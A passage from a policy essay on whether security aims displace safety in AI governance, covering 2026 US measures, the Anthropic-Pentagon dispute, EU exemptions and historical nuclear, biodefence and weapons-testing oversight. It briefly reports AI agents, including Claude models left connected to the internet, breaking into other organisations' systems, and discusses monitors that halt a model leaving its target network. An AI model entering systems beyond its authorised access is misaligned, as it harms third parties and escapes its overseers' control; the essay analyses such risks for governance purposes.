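Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Huang told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned", and a company whose agents break into other people's computers will presumably lose customers. If the Times report is right, that incentive was too weak at OpenAI in the months before its incidents. Amodei, who has called for slower development of frontier models, signed the accord but described it as only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought nothing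 more was needed.

### Three explanations for one year

The claim that security crowds out safety fits the June order fairly well. A defence agency sets the threshold, the benchmark covers only attacks, and secrecy makes the results hard for anyone else to check. The claim fits less well with what happened in September, when the same administration included alignment and unintended hacking in an agreement that the President signed himself.

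The critics can reply that the government used its own powers against misuse and left misbehaviour by the models themselves to the companies. The NSA tests for cyber abilities, while auditors hired by the companies are to look for misbehaviour. The critics' best example is the June licence requirement, which took two of Anthropic's models offline when officials worried about who might get hold of them. No company whose agents broke into real systems seems to have faced anything comparable. The difference may partly reflect how much damage officials expected, since a foreign state with Mythos could do far more harm than a badly configured test. But it is still hard to explain if officials took the two dangers equally seriously.

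The order of events supports the opposing claim, that security brings safety into AI governance. Fear of hacking first got the White House involved in testing frontier models, and within months an intelligence chief was overseeing promises about alignment. The overlap between attacks and accidents helped, because a stray agent inside a company's network looks much like an intruder. But security may deserve less credit. A run of embarrassing failures could have led to the accord without the NSA, and Trump presented it mainly as proof that the industry could govern itself. When he announced it, he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A government would not do this if it thought unreliable models were dangerous whoever owned them.

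Industry preference best explains why both measures are weak. Companies got a shorter window, no licensing under the order, and auditors of their own choosing. But the industry's influence is hard to separate from the administration's dislike of regulation, which would also have favored weak measures. The industry was also less united than this explanation assumes, given Amodei's views. Nor does industry preference explain why Washington acted at all, or why the first measure addressed hackers and the second stray agents. Washington made those choices in response to the year's events.

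The three explanations therefore account for different parts of the record. Mythos and the break-ins determined which dangers reached the President, security officials decided how the government would test for the first of those dangers, and the companies had a large say in limiting what anyone could compel them to do. If the flaw-finding model went through this system today, the NSA could learn how well it can break into a hospital, but only its maker, and eventually an auditor hired by its maker, would check whether it might do so by accident.

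## Whether state control of an AI system makes it safe

The agreements of 2026 left companies in charge of their own models. A government can also take control of a system itself, and some officials talk as if that would make the system safe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

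An AI system under state control may still do something that nobody in the chain of command wanted, because that chain governs people rather than the system. There is a reasonable argument for state control, since an elected government answers to voters and courts, a company answers mostly to its owners, and a chain of command makes it clear who gave an order. But four real systems, two of them automated rather than AI in the modern sense, show that control and safety vary separately.

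| | Reasonably safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Under state control | Auto GCAS, software in American F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands back control. It has saved several pilots. | Patriot, an American air-defence system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. |
| Not under state control | AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It operates no equipment, and a wrong answer mostly wastes a laboratory's time. | The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026, after testers had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. |

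The same government commanded both military systems, Patriot and Auto GCAS. In the British case, Patriot's software classified a returning Tornado as a hostile missile, and the crew had very little time to decide whether to fire. No enemy had interfered and nobody had exceeded their authority, so tighter command would not have prevented the deaths, though better software and training might have. Auto GCAS's engineers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third. That work, rather than Air Force ownership, gives pilots reason to trust the system.

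### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a dangerous system under tight state control. Commanders want a bomb to work every time the president orders its use and never to explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*.

A nuclear bomb could explode without an order because someone set it off deliberately or because of an accident, and engineers have separate remedies for each. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied soldiers were guarding some of them. The lock, called a permissive action link, interrupts the bomb's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. It is a security measure because it can stop adversaries, which here include thieves, rogue officers and allies acting alone.

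Codes restrict who can use a nuclear weapon, but they don't stop a fire or plane crash from setting it off. From the late 1970s, American designers guarded against such accidents with protections that work regardless of who holds the code. They enclosed the parts that set off the explosion in a barrier that blocks stray electricity. Switches called strong links let current through only after they receive a distinctive signal that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to reproduce. Other parts, called weak links, are built to fail early in a fire, which disables the bomb before the strong links can fail. American standards allow less than one chance in a billion of a nuclear explosion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident.

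In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up triggered several of the steps that arm a bomb. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the arming mechanisms, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The US government had rightful control of both bombs until the aircraft failed.

Readiness can conflict with both kinds of protection. For years the U.S. Air Force kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. This made retaliation more certain, but it also raised the risk of a crash. The United States ended the flights after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in 1968 and scattered plutonium over the ice. Locks can also slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set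 the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid any delay. The Air Force has denied this.

Safety and dependability will often conflict in an AI system, although strong and weak links made bombs safer without making them much less dependable. Suppose the military runs the flaw-finding model with a monitor that halts it whenever it may have left the target network. A sensitive monitor will prevent some accidents but also interrupt some legitimate missions. Commanders will notice every needless halt, but nobody will see the accidents it prevented, so most people who complain will want the monitor loosened.

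### Two memorandums

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 was the main American policy on AI in defence and intelligence until June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. They differed mostly in the limits they wrote down and whom they asked to check them.

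| | NSM-25 and its companion framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights and removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, in general terms |
| Risky uses | Risk assessment, realistic testing, human oversight and monitoring, with waivers | Testing required; detailed rules to follow within 90 days |
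| Who tests | The civilian AI Safety Institute for frontier models, including their ability to act autonomously; agencies for their own systems | Defence and intelligence agencies, which must write standard methods within 120 days |
| Companies' power over military systems | No comparable rule | No company may be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's approval |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the new memorandum's passages on civil liberties as lip service. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* defends the change by arguing that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological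 mandates" and left soldiers dependent on single suppliers.

The most serious loss is probably the list of prohibited uses, because a lawyer can check a planned use against a specific prohibition more easily than against a promise to respect the Constitution. The public text of NSPM-11 has no rule about nuclear decisions, though Congress adopted a similar principle as a statement of policy in December 2024, and Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. He also told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm alert, says the update might radically change how the United States uses AI in war.

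### Who may change the system

NSPM-11 still contains safety requirements. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robust systems keep performing outside the conditions their designers intended, steerable ones let people shape their behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllable ones let people monitor and correct what happens. These definitions would also suit civilian uses, such as AI in a hospital. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on these properties, and his definition of incident response covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks.

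The memorandum's next sentence requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system soldiers depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It isn't clear whether officials could approve a company's power to switch a system off, or only its changes to the system. The White House's summary applies the need for approval to both. A model that meets this rule may still be unreliable, and a model can be robust even if its maker is able to switch it off.

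The rule can protect safety. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. An army that tests updates before installing them can avoid that kind of accident. The rule can also hinder safety if the maker of the flaw-finding model discovers that the model strays from its target and officials take weeks to approve the fix.

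Which effect is larger depends mostly on how long approval takes. Let $h$ be the chance on any day that the known fault causes an accident, $d$ the number of days officials need, and $r$ the chance that an untested fix would cause an equally bad accident that their review would have caught. If the army keeps using the model in the meantime, waiting is safer when

$$r > 1-(1-h)^d.$$

If $h$ is 0.5% and $r$ is 2%, a two-day review is worthwhile because it adds only about a 1% risk, but a thirty-day review adds about 14% and isn't. Officials could avoid most of this added risk by suspending the model while they test the fix, but a commander in the middle of an operation may refuse. NSPM-11 sets no deadline for approving a fix and doesn't require anyone to suspend a faulty system.

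The rule changes little for some systems. According to the California court, Claude models on the Pentagon's networks don't change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot see them, alter them or shut them down. To fix a model, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, so it would have to learn of a fault from the Pentagon or its other customers. Under this arrangement, having Anthropic and the Pentagon quickly report faults to each other may improve safety more than a right to make changes.

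Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. In principle this could apply to a company that keeps delivering unreliable models, but the White House presumably had in mind a company that would not let the military decide how to use its models.

### The quarrel over Claude

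American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about safety. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that the limits came from how these models behave and fail, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work where mistakes might be so grave. The objection to surveillance was mostly about rights. Anthropic believed AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. But it also warned that Claude might accidentally collect more about Americans than its user intended.

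Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having a veto. Their spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officers call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it would be a serious problem for missile defence, because a system that has to wait for a phone call fails the "always" half of the dilemma. A blanket ban might also rule out a narrow use that had tested well.

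Still, an "all lawful uses" standard doesn't address Anthropic's safety argument. The law can permit a commander to use a model for a task it does badly, so someone has to judge whether the model is fit for that task. Anthropic has evidence about its model's failures that the Pentagon may lack, while the Pentagon knows the mission and can run its own tests. The two sides were arguing about permission, but they could have agreed on a test that Claude would have to pass before it went into a weapon.

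On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

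Formal designations followed in early March under two laws. Congress wrote one in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the other has separate rules and that challenges under it go to a separate court. Government lawyers later described narrower effects than Hegseth had announced, telling the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

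### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond the 2010 law. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government could not show that the company had any technical means of doing so. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also said that the Pentagon may choose any supplier.

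The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation because they were reluctant to manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

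The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Lin applied a different law, and much of her reasoning about sabotage concerned models already on military networks. Concerns about how Anthropic designs its models can also apply to the next one, which it will train before the Pentagon sees it. The Pentagon's own tests should catch a crude restriction but might miss a subtle one, which is a reason to test any supplier's models carefully.

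The judges' questions at the May hearing show how a worry about safety can become an argument for control. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. Replacing a supplier that seems untrustworthy may give the military more control without making its AI more predictable.

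By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, which had helped analyse intelligence in its Maven system (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed Anthropic in a brief, calling the ruling a danger to every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

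The limit on autonomous weapons was at least partly a safety rule under the test for displacement used here, and it lost its force when the Pentagon dropped the supplier that insisted on it. Officials cited national security, but Lin found that they mainly wanted to make an example of a critic, and the only "adversary" they named was an American company that disagreed with them. State control displaced the rule more clearly than protection against an enemy did. How much safety the public lost also depends on whether the Pentagon would ever have put Claude in an autonomous weapon, which it said it did not want to do.

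### What European law leaves out

European lawmakers have also left military AI mostly to the state. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act still covers police use of a targeting system borrowed from an army to search for suspects, as well as a product sold to both soldiers and hospitals. The developer of a general-purpose model on the European market also keeps its duties under the Act when a defence ministry is a customer, though a version built only for that ministry would probably be exempt.

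The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Governments may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

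Other rules still apply in both cases. In war, commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Most European states have also joined a treaty that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it, and the United States does so as a matter of policy. In peacetime, the European Convention on Human Rights covers intelligence agencies too. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's earlier system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, even though the government had defended it on grounds of national security.

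There are good reasons for the exclusions, which critics sometimes understate. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which would almost certainly not have let the EU inspect their weapons. Civilian product rules are also poorly suited to weapons. An assessor has a clear standard for judging whether a recruitment program is fair to applicants, but a missile is meant to harm people, and the law of war governs whom it may be used against and when. Civilian assessors generally lack security clearances, and technical documents about a weapon's weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy.

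Most of these reasons support secrecy and specialist assessors, but they don't show that military systems need less testing. The laws that still apply were written mainly to restrain what people do on purpose. A legal review assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and a state can complete one without publishing how often the software fails. Governments also decide, at least at first, what counts as national security, so they can be tempted to use the label to avoid an inconvenient rule. If military assessors accept more risk than civilian ones would, as Khlaaf and Myers West fear, an exclusion makes that harder to notice.

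The gap in legal protection is widest for accidents outside war. Suppose a European army orders a version of the flaw-finding model, and during a training exercise the model enters a hospital's network and shuts down its records system. The hospital would have little protection under the law of war and none under the AI Act. It could sue the defence ministry under national law, but the ministry would hold the test results and might be able to keep them secret.

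## What happened to safety in nuclear, biological and weapons programmes

Governments have treated AI as a security matter for only a few years, but they have treated other dangerous technologies that way since the 1940s. If security aims tend to displace safety, we should see it in those older programmes. The American programmes include some with safety failures that lasted for decades, but also the Navy's reactor programme, which has a very good safety record.

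### An agency with three jobs

In 1946, Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. A second law in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC to make weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from those reactors. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the AEC's successor, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

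The hurry came mostly from the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first to offer reactors to other countries, and one AEC commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". They wanted national advantage and were not worried about an attacker. Electricity companies were less eager, since reactors were expensive and might have accidents, so the AEC had to coax them. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation".

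In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners still approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the doubts before starting the reactor. One of the majority explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

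In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The metal came from a safety feature that engineers had added late in the design, so the accident doesn't quite prove the panel right.

Congress responded to the Detroit case in 1957 by requiring public hearings and publication of the panel's reports. In 1961 the AEC stopped having its regulators report to the manager who ran its other programmes, and two years later it moved them to a separate building. But the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and safety.

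That became a problem when companies began ordering much larger reactors. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Engineers had also realised that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the core melted, the containment building might not hold. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test them, but diverted money from the project to breeder reactors.

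In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that emergency cooling would fail in one. Still, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and its congressional overseers, because it was under pressure to license reactors faster and wanted support for the breeder reactor. The results became public anyway, and the hearings that followed took 135 days and further damaged the AEC's reputation.

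Critics compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard a henhouse, but the 1973 oil embargo finally prompted the split. President Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing, presumably to speed it up. In 1974, Congress divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Walker and Wellock judge the AEC less harshly than its critics did, crediting its staff with careful rules that industry often opposed. Even so, safety research lost funding and safety findings became less open, two of the losses in the test for displacement. Security was only part of the cause. Cold War rivalry gave the AEC its conflicting jobs, but by 1970 the pressure came mainly from power shortages and the hope of unlimited energy.

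### The regulator after the split

Separating regulation from promotion did not prevent accidents. In March 1979 about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and shared the information. Containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Because the NRC was not also responsible for promoting nuclear power, it had less reason to hide the problem. After the accident it tightened operator training, put at least two inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to study operating data.

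The split lasted, and both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). But the NRC's independence has weakened considerably since 2025. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that President Trump fired a commissioner in June 2025, that more than a tenth of the staff left within a year, and that the White House now reviews draft rules before the public sees them. Energy Department officials sit on a board that guides the NRC's reorganisation. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

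In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. One of its proposals would drop a fifty-year-old principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change only removes ambiguity, because the limits stay the same (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, roughly ten chest X-rays. The NRC expects actual doses to stay far below the limits, partly because working in high radiation is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases.

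In October 2026 the NRC also finished a rule that lets companies use test data from Energy Department and military reactor projects when they apply for commercial licences. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences that could affect safety. This seems sensible if NRC staff check the data. A former NRC chair, Steve Burns, told Camacho that the real test would be how the agency treats designs that the other departments have already approved.

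Trump's order describes abundant energy as a matter of national and economic security, and he wants more of it partly for AI data centres. As in the 1950s, the pressure on the regulator comes more from competition than from the threat of attack. This pressure doesn't always speed up rulemaking. A proposed rule on fusion energy went to the White House for review in July 2025 and was still there in February 2026.

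### The weapons plants

The AEC's plutonium and uranium plants had no outside regulator. Contractors ran them, and the agency that owned them, first the AEC and later the Energy Department, judged whether they were safe.

The Hanford plant in Washington state released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it by the end of 1947. That is at least 35,000 times as much as escaped from Three Mile Island. The government wanted plutonium quickly, so workers processed reactor fuel before most of the iodine had decayed. In December 1949 Hanford released several thousand curies more on purpose, in an experiment to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned the extent of these releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old documents. Hanford also has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and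 chemical waste in underground tanks.

By the end of 1988 the Energy Department had stopped its remaining production reactors, largely for safety reasons. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that year because of growing concerns about protection for workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* by Sosson (2026), an Energy Department official. The law, as quoted by Sosson, describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants, so Congress kept this double role and added an outside adviser. The five-member board can investigate, demand reports and make formal recommendations that the secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant.

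The arrangement lasted more than thirty years, then began to fail because nobody filled the board's empty seats. The board lost its three-member quorum in early 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that only one member remained after the acting chairman's term ended that October. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, notes that a 2020 law stops most members from staying on after their terms expire. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, reported that a year without a quorum would leave the board able to offer only nonbinding advice.

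The board's engineers kept working. The departing chairman delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the Energy Department, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication. Eight days before his term ended, the board had sent the department a report on the plutonium building at Los Alamos, where the government is expanding production of bomb cores. The empty seats have weakened outside oversight while production is increasing. Officials have not given security as a reason for leaving them empty, so the reason may be neglect or a general dislike of oversight.

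### The Navy's reactors

The Navy's nuclear programme shared the AEC's secrecy and urgency. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, started it jointly with the AEC in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The programme's director controls almost everything to do with naval reactors, from research and construction to crew training, radiation protection and disposal. The programme therefore judges the safety of its own reactors, as the AEC did.

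The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has had much better results. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs it with the Navy, counts 97 reactors in operation and over 7,600 reactor-years of experience (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The programme told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2017 that it had never had a nuclear accident or a release of radioactivity that would affect human health.

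These are the programme's own figures, and even if they are complete, they prove a little less than they seem to. American civilian power reactors have had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy should have expected about $7{,}600/5{,}000 \approx 1.5$ meltdowns. The chance of having none would still be

$$e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22,$$

so a navy no safer than the civilian industry would have a clean record about one time in five. If the Detroit reactor counts as a second civilian meltdown, the chance falls to about 5%. Naval reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones, which makes some accidents easier to contain, though operating them in a submarine is harder.

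The clean record covers only the reactors. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's leading explanation is that a leak caused the reactor to shut down automatically, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. No fuel melted, but a safe reactor shutdown can still endanger a crew. The Navy responded with much stricter checks on the parts that keep water out and help a submarine surface.

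Rickover attributed the programme's record to personal responsibility. *Access anywhere, anytime* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) quotes him as saying that you can share responsibility with others, "but your portion is not diminished". He interviewed officers himself and could reject a design or a candidate. By law, his successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to face the results of their decisions.

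The programme also publishes more than its military purpose might suggest. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) covers its effects outside the ships, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers its workers' radiation exposure. The director approves these reports, so they aren't independent checks, but port cities and workers can compare them with their own measurements.

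### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government responded by funding more research on dangerous germs. According to GAO, the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment, BSL-4, rose from 5 before the attacks to 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* reports that 1,362 laboratories at the next level down were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2008.

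More laboratories meant more people with access to deadly organisms, which was a risk to security as well as safety. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, although Medical Xpress (2013) notes that he died before the case could go to court and that doubts persist.

In 2001 and 2002, Congress tightened access to especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government lists as "select agents". Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, and their staff must pass FBI checks. Although these are security rules, they also require safety plans and accident reports. For organisms not on the list, much of the government's biosafety advice was voluntary, and no agency was responsible for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories.

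GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that there was still no national assessment of how many such laboratories the country needed. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that in 2014 the CDC exposed dozens of its own staff to possibly live anthrax, and that GAO described oversight as fragmented and self-policing. In 2015 the Army discovered that one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories for about a decade, believing it was dead. The Scientist's *Security lapses in handling of deadly pathogens* reports that a later GAO review found the programme overseeing 276 laboratories still lacked independence. The CDC and the Agriculture Department ran the programme and had to inspect their own laboratories.

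There is no reliable accident rate for laboratory work with select agents. The CDC received 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected laboratory workers, none of whom is known to have infected anyone else. That is fairly reassuring, but calculating a rate would also require the number of hours people worked with these agents, which nobody collected nationally. Laboratories also don't report every incident. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection in 2006, and the CDC learned of it only after an outside campaigner obtained the records.

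The government expanded a dangerous activity for security reasons much faster than it expanded safety oversight. This isn't displacement in the strict sense, because biosafety rules did not weaken after 2001.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

A weapon can fail because an enemy defeats it or because it never worked properly, and the services that buy weapons have little wish to discover that one doesn't work. In 1983 Congress created an independent testing office in the Pentagon, whose director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. Two years later the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had cost about $1.8 billion, after it performed poorly in tests. The office doesn't only deal with safety, but its work bears on safety because soldiers can die when a weapon malfunctions,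 as happened in the Patriot shootings in Iraq.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office from 94 staff to 46, citing cost and duplication, not secrecy. By August it oversaw 152 programmes, down from 251, and had stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). Some of the programmes it dropped may have needed little oversight. But Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office has warned that new weapons may reach troops faster than the testing office can check them.

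On 30 July 2026 the office removed public links to 25 years of its annual reports and moved the reports to a network for people with military access cards. The stated reason was that adversaries could use AI to search the reports for weaknesses (*Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*). That risk is real, since AI can combine facts from hundreds of pages that no single analyst would connect. It may justify leaving some details out of future reports, but it is a poor reason to hide old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded years ago. The watchdog group POGO has already put copies back online.

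Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter that August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that the law requires an unclassified report to Congress even when the full version is secret, and that the Pentagon had understood this for over 40 years. The removal is the clearest case of displacement here, because the office became less open and officials gave security as the reason. The staff cuts are a less clear case, though they came from the same wish to field weapons quickly.

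### Why the Navy did better

Four explanations are common: secrecy, putting one body in charge of both output and safety, unclear responsibility for accidents, and lack of technical skill.

| | Secrecy | Did the operator judge safety? | Who suffers first from a failure? | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors under the AEC | Some | Companies ran them, but the AEC both promoted and regulated them | Plant workers and neighbours | High, with too few reviewers |
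| Weapons plants | Heavy | Yes, with an outside adviser since 1988 | Workers and neighbours, often decades later | High, but focused on production |
| Naval reactors | Heavy | Yes | The crew | High |
| Biodefence laboratories | Some | Often | Laboratory workers | Uneven |
| Weapons testing | Some | No | Soldiers | High, with fewer staff since 2025 |

The Navy and the weapons plants both worked under heavy secrecy, so secrecy can't explain why the Navy succeeded and the plants failed. But it helps explain why the plants' failure lasted so long. Hanford's neighbours waited about forty years to learn what had happened to them, while the AEC's cooling results leaked within months.

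A double role doesn't explain the difference either, because the Navy's director has one too. Skill is necessary but not enough, because the AEC's own researchers found the problem with emergency cooling and their superiors tried to keep it quiet.

Responsibility for accidents is the explanation that best fits these cases. Crews live a few yards from a naval reactor, an accident could lose the Navy the ship and its access to foreign ports, and it is clear which admiral would be to blame. Hanford's managers got credit for producing plutonium immediately, while any cancers from its radiation would appear years later in people they had never met. No agency was responsible for the total risk from the biodefence laboratories.

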